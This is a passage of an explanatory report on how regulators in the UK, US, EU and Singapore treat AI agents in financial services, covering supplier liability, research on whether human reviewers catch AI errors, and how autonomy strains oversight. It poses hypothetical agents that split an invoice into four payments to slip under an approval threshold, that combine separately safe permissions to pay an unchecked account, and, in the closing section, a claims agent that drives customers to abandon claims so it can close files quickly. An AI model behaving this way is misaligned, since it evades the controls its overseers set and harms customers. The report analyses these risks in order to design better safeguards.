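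The financial industry is divided on how much guidance it wants. TheCityUK, a lobby group for UK financial services, told the Mills review that its members needed more clarity on how existing rules apply to particular uses of AI. Some members wanted illustrative scenarios from the FCA, while others wanted clarification only on clearly defined problems for which there was evidence.

The speed of AI development is a convincing argument against rules that name a technology or prescribe a testing method, but a much weaker one against rules about what a firm must be able to do. For example, a requirement to keep enough information to reopen any refused claim for six years would have made sense for paper files and would still make sense for whatever model an insurer buys in 2028. The FCA could write more rules of this kind without predicting how AI will develop.

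### US banks and SR 26-2

US banking agencies have had guidance on models since 2011, when the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7. It defined a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. A typical example is a credit model that estimates a borrower's chance of default at 4%. Banks were to list and monitor their models and have people independent of the developers validate them. The guidance called this critical review "effective challenge", and reviewers needed enough expertise and influence to get a bad model changed.

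In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their earlier guidance on model risk management with SR 26-2. The new guidance is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and gives banks more freedom to match their risk management to each model's importance. It still covers conventional machine learning, but the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because they consider these technologies novel and rapidly changing.

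Although the guidance excludes agents, the agencies expect a bank to use its general risk management and governance to choose controls for them, as for any other system the guidance leaves out. Banks must still operate safely and soundly, and the agencies' 2023 guidance on third-party relationships applies if a supplier provides the agent. Consumer law also applies. For example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

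Suppose a bank's lending agent reads an applicant's payslip, sends the income figure to a credit model and refuses the loan if the estimated risk is too high. The agent misreads $5,200 a month as $2,500. The credit model correctly calculates the risk of lending to someone who earns $2,500, and the agent refuses the loan. SR 26-2 covers the credit model but not the agent that made the mistake. A bank that validated only what the guidance covers could pass every check and keep refusing people who should get loans. It would also have given this applicant the wrong reason for the refusal, insufficient income.

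There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Validators of a credit model can compare its predicted defaults with actual defaults, but an agent that reads files, calls other software and writes letters has no single output to test in this way. Applying the old methods to agents could add a lot of paperwork without making them much safer. But banks have reason to want guidance because agents are new, and without it, examiners at different agencies may judge similar agents by different standards. The agencies said they would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, which suggests they see the exclusion as temporary.

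The agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism simply for departing from SR 26-2, even for models it covers. They can still act if poor control of a model leads to a breach of law or an unsafe practice.

### Brokers and FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. In a June 2024 notice, it told firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, including tools from outside suppliers. The central rule, Rule 3110, requires firms to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities law. For instance, a firm that used an AI model to review its employees' emails would need procedures to check that the model worked.

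In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended, mishandle sensitive data and take so many steps that it is hard to reconstruct what happened. Without creating new duties, it suggested that firms monitor which systems an agent can reach, decide where a human must step in, log the agent's actions and restrict what it can do.

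Some of FINRA's older rules are much more specific about what a human must do. A registered principal (a qualified supervisor) must generally approve a written communication before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to 25 or fewer count as correspondence, which the firm must supervise but need not approve beforehand.

AI makes this threshold less useful. A broker's AI agent could write a different message for each of 10,000 customers, all encouraging them to buy the same fund. If each message counts as separate correspondence, a principal doesn't have to approve it in advance, as they would a standard letter sent to the same customers. FINRA could argue that the messages are one communication with minor variations, but this would be harder to argue as the messages became more personal. The firm's general duty of supervision would still apply, and may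 be the better protection.

### The Financial Stability Board's sound practices

In a November 2024 report, the FSB identified dependence on a few suppliers, similar behaviour across markets, cyberattacks and poor model governance as the main ways AI could threaten financial stability. In June 2026 it proposed 12 sound practices for individual firms. These include the limits on agents described earlier: forbidden actions, actions that need human approval, and possibly two authorisations for transactions above a threshold.

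A bank that lets an agent manage a company's cash could apply these ideas fairly directly. It might forbid the agent from opening accounts or borrowing, require approval for payments to new recipients, and require two people to authorise payments above £50,000. The agent could make smaller payments to known recipients without approval.

An agent can avoid a threshold like this by splitting a payment. It could pay a £180,000 invoice in four payments of £45,000, none of which would need authorisation. It might do so without intending to evade the control. If its instructions reward prompt payment and large payments wait two days for signatures, splitting the invoice is the quickest way to finish the task. The bank would do better to apply the threshold to the total the agent pays one recipient in, say, 30 days. It would also need to treat linked companies as one recipient, which is harder.

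The FSB suggests giving each agent a documented identifier. If five agents share one login, the bank may not be able to tell whether one of them split an invoice or several paid separate bills. With an identifier for each, the bank can add up what each agent did and suspend only the one at fault.

The June text was a draft for comment. In one response, IMDA recommended expanding an agent's authority in stages, which would fill a gap in a scheme based only on fixed limits. The FSB cannot impose these practices on firms, so they will matter mainly if national supervisors use them in their own guidance and examinations.

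### When a supplier's model fails

Supervisors broadly agree that a regulated firm is answerable to them when a model it bought from a supplier makes a harmful decision. CNA reported that in Singapore this covers AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, so an insurer would remain responsible even if the supplier ran the entire claims agent on its own servers. The US agencies' third-party guidance, FINRA's rules and EIOPA's Opinion for European insurers lead to the same result.

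Many firms depend on suppliers for their AI. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found that a third of AI uses in UK financial services were third-party implementations. The three most common suppliers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named and 73% of the cloud providers, according to Lewis Silkin (2024). In the same survey, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The survey predates most firms' use of agents, and dependence on suppliers may well have grown since. In March 2026 the FCA flagged investment firms' reliance on third-party providers as a concentration risk, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*.

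Holding the firm responsible makes sense for most failures. The firm chose the system, decided what it could do alone and has the relationship with the customer. A model that misreads one policy in 50 does little harm if it drafts notes for a handler but a lot if it refuses claims, and the supplier does not control how the firm uses it. If the firm could blame the supplier, it would have less reason to test what it bought.

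The firm can try to recover its losses from the supplier, but the contract may not allow it to recover much. Suppose the claims agent's supplier charges £400,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees. A faulty update causes £1 million of wrong payments that the insurer cannot get back from customers. Even if the supplier accepts full blame, the insurer bears

$$£1{,}000{,}000 - £400{,}000 = £600{,}000$$

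A large bank might negotiate a higher limit, but a small broker buying a standard product probably couldn't. UK firms also cannot insure against FCA fines.

This approach holds firms responsible for suppliers' models that they may have no power to fix. If 50 insurers use the same model, each must test it separately, and perhaps none can make the supplier correct a fault. A supervisor with authority over the supplier could deal with the fault once for all 50. TheCityUK's members particularly wanted clarity about supply chains that include unregulated technology companies.

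Some supervisors have gained direct authority over financial firms' important suppliers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the European supervisory authorities designated 19 critical technology providers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. They can inspect these companies and impose daily penalties for failing to cooperate. The list did not include OpenAI, although many firms get its models through Microsoft. The UK has a similar regime, but the Treasury Committee found in January 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any companies. In the United States, the banking agencies can examine companies that perform certain services for banks.

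These powers mainly concern outages, cyberattacks and other threats to continuity of service. They would help if the model behind the claims agent went offline for a week, but much less if it stayed online and misread an exclusion in thousands of policies, because to the supplier the service would be working normally.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to dealing with wrong decisions, because it gives developers of high-risk systems their own duties on testing and data. Systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness count as high-risk. If a bank uses a general-purpose model not intended for lending to decide who gets credit, the bank legally becomes the system's developer and takes on those duties. It may then have to document a system whose most important component it did not build and cannot inspect. The Act requires component suppliers to give developers of high-risk systems the information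 they need, which should help, but a small bank may struggle to enforce this against a large AI company.

### Principles or detailed rules?

| Source | Does it cover AI agents? | Role of humans | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS guidelines | Yes, with more guidance possible after a 2027 consultation | Oversight in proportion to risk, according to the draft | Guidelines, phased in from October 2027 to October 2028 |
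| FCA papers | Yes, in the November paper | Depends on the firm's existing duties | No new rules, but the existing duties bind |
| SR 26-2 | No | For agents, the bank decides under its general risk management | Not binding |
| FINRA | Yes, under its existing rules | A principal approves some communications in advance | The rules bind, but the suggestions on agents do not |
| FSB sound practices | Yes | Firms decide which actions need approval | Not binding |

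China's supervisor goes further than any of these, requiring a human to make the final decision in high-risk work if the AI is not explainable enough. Most of the others specify a result, such as adequate oversight, and let the firm decide how to achieve it. Fintech News Singapore reported that MAS's chairman, Gan Kim Yong, defended this approach as letting firms manage risk proportionately as AI evolves.

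Detailed rules are easier to check than principles. An examiner can establish within minutes whether a principal approved a letter, but may need weeks to decide whether an agent's oversight was adequate, and two examiners may disagree. But a detailed rule can miss new ways of doing the same thing, as FINRA's limit of 25 investors misses personalised messages. Principles cover these new cases, but a firm may learn what they required only after something has gone wrong.

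The choice between binding rules and guidance may matter less than how closely supervisors examine firms. SR 11-7 was never a binding rule, yet large US banks built whole departments to validate models, largely because examiners kept asking for the results. A supervisor that published similar principles for agents without examining firms could not expect the same response. The FCA plans to test how firms use AI, according to EconoTimes, and those tests could give its published examples much more influence than they would have alone.

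## Does human review of AI decisions catch errors?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's errors, but experiments suggest they miss many and sometimes replace correct answers with wrong ones. Rules that require prior human approval depend on the reviewer having enough time, the right information, the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to disagree. A claims handler who lacks any of these can end up approving a wrong refusal.

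### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The experiment closest to financial work comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose whom to lend to or hire from each of 12 pairs of applicants. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, and 477 saw them from a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

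The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed arithmetic task and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the discriminatory AI discriminated against women.

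They did not follow either system closely. When the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

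The professionals did not rely less on the AI when its advice was discriminatory, which is the more worrying result for prior approval. If a bank trained its reviewers to be more sceptical of AI in general, they might reject more good advice along with the bad.

The experiment is good evidence that adding a human does not automatically remove an AI system's bias. It is weaker evidence of how many wrongly refused claims a claims handler would catch, because the professionals saw only six facts about each person and had no file to investigate.

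### Time and effort

Correcting an AI system usually takes longer than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

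Claims software can easily create the same imbalance. A handler might confirm the agent's refusal with one click, while reversing it means writing a note, calculating a payment and asking a manager. Even a conscientious handler with 80 files to clear by five o'clock has a reason to confirm the refusal.

### Skill and attention

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little skill or interest in the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine studies that found it paid online workers to make judgements in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none. The survey's counts are approximate, since its subtotals add up to ten studies, not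 nine, but the pattern is plausible. The experiments with online workers probably exaggerate how often a careful professional accepts bad advice, though they may be a fair guide to a professional who is rushing.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar result from 2020, in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

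A better AI system can also make people worse at reviewing its decisions. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier study of recruiters in which the more experienced ones benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when given higher-quality AI. They had apparently stopped paying attention to a system that was usually right.

Rare errors are hard to spot even without AI. In a study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A handler whose AI agent is wrong 2% of the time sees 49 correct suggestions for every wrong one, so making the agent more accurate may lower the share of errors the handler catches. Customers could still be better off. If the agent's error rate halved and the handler's catch rate fell from 40% to 20%,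 a third fewer errors would get through.

### What the reviewer can see

Supervisors often ask firms to make AI explainable, partly so that reviewers can judge it. The evidence that explanations help reviewers do so is mixed. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals could see how each characteristic, including gender and nationality, affected the AI's grade, but they still followed both systems equally. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even when given an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

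More encouragingly, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness led people to make fairer decisions in a simulated parole task. But fairer decisions are not necessarily more accurate, because a reviewer could treat every group equally while missing the same share of errors in each. The experiment also measured automation bias by how often people agreed with the AI. Agreement is a problem only when the AI is wrong, so an insurer should measure how often its handlers agree with wrong suggestions.

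To catch errors, a claims handler probably needs the evidence in the case more than an explanation of the model. For example, a burglar takes a customer's keys from her hall and steals her car, and the AI agent refuses her claim because its summary says she "left the keys with the vehicle". A handler who reads only the summary will agree with the refusal, but could find the mistake in a minute if the screen also showed the customer's own statement beside the exclusion.

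### When officials overrode the score

Officials overrode statistical scores long before generative AI, with mixed results. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. Most experiments last a single session, which is too short to detect such a change. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design trials that follow people for longer.

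Overrides helped in a well-known child welfare case. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, which probably let them notice when a score didn't match it.

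*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) found that managers who more often overrode a job test's recommendations hired employees who left sooner. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) studied a European bank's loan officers, whose pay depended on how much they lent. When an applicant failed the score, these officers were more likely to change the information they had entered and try again, working around the scoring system instead of openly overriding it.

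Overrides seem most useful when the human knows something relevant that the system does not and has no incentive to ignore it. Consistent with this, HIIG, a Berlin research institute, found in a case study of credit lending that human judgement was particularly important in ambiguous cases. But a case study can't establish how often that judgement is right.

A formal right to override an AI may not give reviewers much practical authority. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study and found that these participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Two American lawsuits concern reviewers who allegedly had no real opportunity to disagree.

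### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. Patients then sued, alleging that in two months of 2022 Cigna's doctors used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

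Cigna disputes this account and called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It says that PxDx identifies claims whose diagnosis codes do not meet Cigna's coverage policy for the procedure, and that a medical director then reviews the basic information and decides whether to approve the denial. Cigna also argues that PxDx speeds up payment of valid claims, and that its doctors reverse denials on appeal when they receive evidence of medical need. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". PxDx does sound much simpler than a modern AI system, but either would raise the same dispute about what counts as human review.

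In March 2025, a federal court let part of the case proceed (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). The judge assumed that the allegations were true, as courts generally do at that stage. Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system. The judge rejected a reading that let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of the California law that reserves denials based on medical necessity for clinicians.

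Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Cigna's evidence also showed that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six patients, so those three could not challenge its use.

The parties were still gathering evidence in August 2026. Their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed filing arguments between October 2026 and March 2027 on whether the case could proceed as a class action. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true, but its order suggests that an insurer that promises a human decision may break that promise if the human only clicks a button.

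### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth, another large US health insurer, is more about whether reviewers could overrule a tool than whether they had enough time. The customers had Medicare Advantage plans, private plans offered through Medicare, the US government's health programme mainly for older people. The nH Predict tool compares a patient with similar patients to estimate how much care they will need after a serious illness. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement and threatened to dismiss employees who didn't follow them. If so, giving reviewers more time or training would have made little difference.

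The company disputes this. Its subsidiary Optum said that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary and that nH Predict only helps plan a patient's recovery, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

The plaintiffs also allege that more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. That rate covers only the denials patients appealed, so it can't show what share of all denials were wrong. If 20 of 1,000 patients appealed and 18 won, the reversal rate would be 90%, but the other 980 might have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal. A rate that high would still be a good reason for an insurer to re-examine denials that nobody had challenged.

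In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The remaining two concern the contract, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

In March 2026, the same court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, how the company rewarded and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and what its internal AI Review Board did. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left open whether the tool makes coverage decisions. It cites a US Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the insurer started using nH Predict and naviHealth, the company that runs the tool. The timing suggests a link, but UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth's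 whole process along with its software, so the software's effect can't be separated from the rest.

The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in September, gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to submit expert evidence on whether the case can proceed as a class action. The court therefore still seems unlikely to decide the main allegations soon.

### Reviewing the claims agent's referrals

The motor insurer's AI agent refers 20,000 claims a year to handlers, often with a suggested decision. Six minutes on each would take

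$$20{,}000 \times 6 \text{ minutes} = 2{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

At the speed alleged in the Cigna case, the handlers would finish the whole year's referrals in less than a day:

$$20{,}000 \times 1.2 \text{ seconds} = 24{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 6.7 \text{ hours}$$

In the earlier example, each handler settled 1,000 claims a year, or roughly an hour and a half per claim. Even with six minutes per claim, a reviewer can check the agent's work but cannot repeat the investigation.

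Suppose 2% of the agent's suggestions are wrong and the handlers catch 40% of the errors. The 40% is invented, but it is not far below the 46% that very experienced radiologists managed. The handlers then catch 160 of the 400 errors and miss 240, so the insurer spends 12.5 hours of review for each error caught.

The handlers may also reverse suggestions that were right. If they do this to just 1% of the 19,600 correct ones, they add 196 errors:

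$$400 - 160 + 196 = 436$$

The insurer would then make more mistakes with review than without it. Some mistakes matter more than others, so a handler who stops a ruinous refusal but causes one or two small overpayments has probably done well. But an insurer that counts only the errors its handlers catch, and not the ones they introduce, will overestimate the value of review.

### Ways to improve review

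An insurer can measure its handlers' catch rate by adding test cases with known errors to their queue. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. With 200 test cases, the insurer could estimate a catch rate of 40% to within about seven percentage points. With 20, the margin would be about 21 points, too wide to be much use for judging an individual handler. The tests may also keep handlers more alert by making errors less rare, as the image-search experiment suggests. The tests work only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and the insurer must make sure that no test decision reaches a customer.

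The insurer could test whether the agent's suggestions help or mislead its handlers by using the design of *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In that experiment, military cadets and members of the public identified aircraft before and after receiving advice, and the researchers randomised whether the advice was right. A handler could likewise record a decision on a test case, see the agent's suggestion and decide again.

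Asking handlers for their own answer before showing them the AI's may also reduce automation bias in ordinary work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). As a group, these methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, although people liked them less. They also take time, so an insurer might reserve them for refusals of large claims.

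Requiring handlers to give written reasons can help or backfire, depending on when they must give them. If handlers must justify only their disagreements with the agent, agreeing takes less work, and the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that they will correct fewer errors. A better rule would require a reason for every refusal, whether or not the handler agrees with the agent. The reason should cite something in the file, since handlers could otherwise paste "policy terms apply" into every letter.

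A second reader could catch many of the errors that the first one misses. If two handlers each catch 40% independently, both miss 36% of the errors:

$$400 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 144$$

That is 96 fewer than with one handler, and it takes another 2,000 hours of work. The benefit shrinks if the second handler can see the first one's decision, or if the same summary misleads both. The second handler should therefore start from the original documents without knowing what the first decided.

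An insurer could instead spend more time on fewer claims. The table compares several ways to review the referrals. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a 20-minute review catches 70% of errors and that 300 of the 400 errors are among the 6,000 claims with the highest risk scores. They exclude correct suggestions that handlers reverse.

| Method | Hours | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
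|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One handler, six minutes on every claim | 2,000 | 160 | 240 |
| Two independent handlers, six minutes each on every claim | 4,000 | 256 | 144 |
| One handler, 20 minutes on the 6,000 riskiest claims | 2,000 | 210 | 190 |
| One handler, 20 minutes on 6,000 random claims | 2,000 | 84 | 316 |

The best evidence for matching the amount of human review to risk comes from medicine. In one arm of MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, an AI system sent most mammograms to one radiologist and only the riskiest to two. Lång and colleagues (2023) reported that radiologists in this arm did 44% less reading than those using standard double reading, and found at least as many cancers. Insurers may not get the same result, because medical researchers can often confirm a missed cancer later, whereas an insurer's wrong refusal may never be discovered.

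Reviewing only the riskiest claims also lets 14,000 suggestions take effect without human approval, which would break a rule requiring prior approval. Such a review would miss any fault that the risk score does not detect. A small random sample of the other claims could reveal these faults, so the insurer needs some random review even though it catches fewer errors per hour.

Handlers also need to learn how their decisions turned out. Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they lacked this feedback. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. An insurer could send handlers the results of complaints and test cases each month.

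Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, argues that firms should not rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. If the motor insurer's human review failed such a test, the insurer would have reason to stop showing handlers the agent's suggestions and have them decide the referred claims from the original files, at least until it had a form of review that worked.

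## Do these rules still work as systems act with more autonomy?

Greater autonomy weakens the rules on human control much more than the rules on who is responsible. An insurer is still responsible for its AI claims agent however independently the agent works, but employees have fewer chances to stop a wrong decision and may be unable to reconstruct it afterwards. Mills, quoted in Health & Protection, says the UK framework was designed for decisions that people make and approve, and that AI changes this.

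### Speed

Reuters reported in *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that NatWest, Lloyds and Starling were preparing to test agents with retail customers, after using AI mostly in the back office. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA's main concern is agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions "at speed and scale".

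Speed mainly weakens monitoring. The number of decisions an agent makes before someone stops it is its rate multiplied by the time people take to notice and react. Suppose a hailstorm brings the motor insurer 8,000 claims, and its agent settles 4,000 an hour. If a manager takes 30 minutes to spot a fault and stop the agent, it has already decided

$$4{,}000 \times 0.5 = 2{,}000 \text{ claims}$$

The insurer's 100 human handlers settle about 400 claims in a working day, so they would have decided about 27 in the same half hour.

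Prior approval still works at this speed, because a handler must agree to each payment before it goes out. But at six minutes each, approving all 8,000 claims would take 800 hours, and the insurer would be tempted to shorten the reviews or drop the approval requirement. In *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight* (Snape, 2026), the insurance broker Lockton warns that human safeguards lose their effectiveness in autonomous transactions, which could change how insurers price the risk.

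The simplest remedy is to slow the agent down. With a cap of 500 claims an hour, the same fault would affect 250 claims instead of 2,000, and the agent would clear the storm's claims in 16 hours instead of two. Few customers would mind the longer wait. A trading firm can't slow its agent down as easily because prices move while the agent waits, so speed is a more serious problem in markets than in claims.

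### Long chains of steps

Suppose the claims agent takes 20 steps to settle a claim and gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance that it makes none is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

Some of the errors in the other 18% of claims will be harmless, and later steps may correct others. But an insurer that validated each step separately would see 20 good results and might approve a chain that often goes wrong. Validation before use therefore has to cover claims from start to finish.

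Chains of agents also weaken prior approval, because the handler at the end sees only what the earlier steps passed on. Han describes a lending chain in which one agent retrieves the applicant's file, a second assesses the risk and a third decides. If the second agent's summary leaves out a source of income, the third may refuse the loan and explain its decision accurately, even though it relied on the wrong income. Han's "verifiability gap" measures how far a firm's evidence falls short of what an agent's authority requires.

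Han supports this with a result from information theory. If each step sees only the output of the step before it, later steps cannot recover facts that an earlier one dropped. For example, if each of ten handovers preserves at most 90% of the information that distinguishes one case from another, at most 35% survives:

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The result no longer applies if a later step goes back to the original file, which suggests requiring such a check before any refusal. Han's own remedy is to keep a record of what each step received and passed on. One missing record can prevent an auditor from reconstructing the whole decision, even if the others are complete.

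### Agents that pass work to other agents

Dividing a task among several agents can change the decision even if they all use the same model. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to a small AI model working alone, and then to a chain of ten agents running that model. With randomness set as low as possible, each arrangement made the same decision every time it was given the same case. Yet the two agreed on only 16 of the 32 cases, so a firm that had validated only the single agent would have learned little about how the chain would decide.

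Some larger teams gave consistent answers because they had almost stopped distinguishing between cases. When Han used 32 real credit applications, a 50-agent team running one model refused 30 of them, while a team running another model referred 30 to a human. A single agent approved all 32 applicants in every run, including 12 whom an earlier credit model had refused. This agent would have received a perfect score from monitoring that tracked only consistency.

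These experiments are better evidence that the failure can happen than of how often it does. Han mostly used small models, and adding agents also changed how much text they had to process. However, a much stronger commercial model also distinguished less between the invented cases when it worked in a large team. An insurer can test for this cheaply by giving its agents a known mix of valid and invalid old claims.

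A group of systems can also discriminate while each one passes its own checks. Researchers at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated 200 credit components assessing two groups of equally creditworthy applicants. One group had thin credit files, which made estimates of their creditworthiness less certain. Each component lowered an applicant's score to allow for uncertainty:

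$$\text{score} = \text{estimated creditworthiness} - \text{caution} \times \text{uncertainty}$$

The check on each component asked only whether applicants with the same score got the same decision, and they always did. In the simulation, average creditworthiness was 0.5, and uncertainty was 0.30 for ordinary files and 0.65 for thin ones. At the average starting caution of 0.3, and ignoring random error, an average applicant would score

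$$0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.41 \quad \text{or} \quad 0.5 - 0.3 \times 0.65 \approx 0.31$$

As the components became more cautious in response to shared losses, the gap in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, but no checks failed. When the researchers added a monitor that tracked the overall gap and restricted components if the gap exceeded five points, it stayed at 5.2 points.

The gap grew largely because the simulation's rules made the components more cautious, on average, at every step. The monitor could also measure the gap directly, whereas a real lender may not know which group an applicant belongs to. A single scoring model with the same penalty could produce a similar gap, so the problem isn't specific to teams of agents, and the researchers say their example is not a general proof about how agents interact. Their narrower conclusion, that a lender has to check its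 overall pattern of approvals, still seems right. That pattern can also be examined under US fair-lending law.

The Santander researchers also describe a failure more specific to teams, in which permissions that are safe separately become dangerous together. One of the motor insurer's agents might be allowed to update customers' bank details, and another to pay approved claims. Together they could send money to a new account that no human had checked. Insurers have long divided such duties between employees for this reason, but a supervisor who examined each agent's limits separately would miss the combination.

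### Frequent updates

Firms validate a system before use, assuming they will then use the system they tested. Burning Cost (2026), a blog on insurance pricing, reports that Mills questioned this assumption at the start of his review. He said the FCA's framework was built for models that change infrequently and behave predictably, and asked what reasonable steps would mean for models that don't.

Han tested the effect of updates by giving the 32 invented cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus model over 185 days. The second release made the same decisions as the first, but agreement then fell to 29 of the 32 cases. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy", so the new decisions were not necessarily worse. The third and fourth releases departed from the first on different cases, so a firm would find it hard to guess which past decisions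 to recheck. Anthropic had also withdrawn a setting that reduces randomness, so a firm could no longer rerun a decision under the old conditions.

Conventional models have a milder version of the same problem. The experiment in which a refresh moved one applicant's score by 0.0092 used a simple statistical model, which Han refitted with a third more data. Its overall accuracy barely changed, but it made different decisions on 23 of 1,937 applicants, all of whom had scores close to a threshold. If an update changed the claims agent's decisions at the same rate, it would affect

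$$80{,}000 \times \frac{23}{1{,}937} \approx 950 \text{ claims a year}$$

Han kept the old credit model and so could reproduce the original decisions exactly. An insurer that rents its model from an outside company usually can't do this. Han advises insurers in that position to run a model in-house or delegate less.

For a customer whose claim was refused, reproducing the decision matters less than Han's argument suggests, because a handler can decide the claim again from the original file without the old model. Reproduction is more useful for finding out what went wrong and who else it affected. It could also help a manager show that the version they approved did not have the fault.

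Updates to widely used systems can affect many firms at once. Han examined 24.4 million US mortgage applications from 2019 to 2023 and found that two underwriting systems assessed 78% to 90% of the automated decisions each year. Lenders therefore depend on the same systems, but these figures are not evidence that an update has ever left them all unable to explain past decisions.

### Behaviour the firm did not foresee

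Suppose the insurer tells its claims agent to close files quickly. The agent starts asking customers for more documents, and many give up, so it closes their claims as abandoned. Each request looks reasonable. The agent stays within its payment limits, and a handler who checks a sample of its refusals would miss the problem, because the agent has not formally refused anyone.

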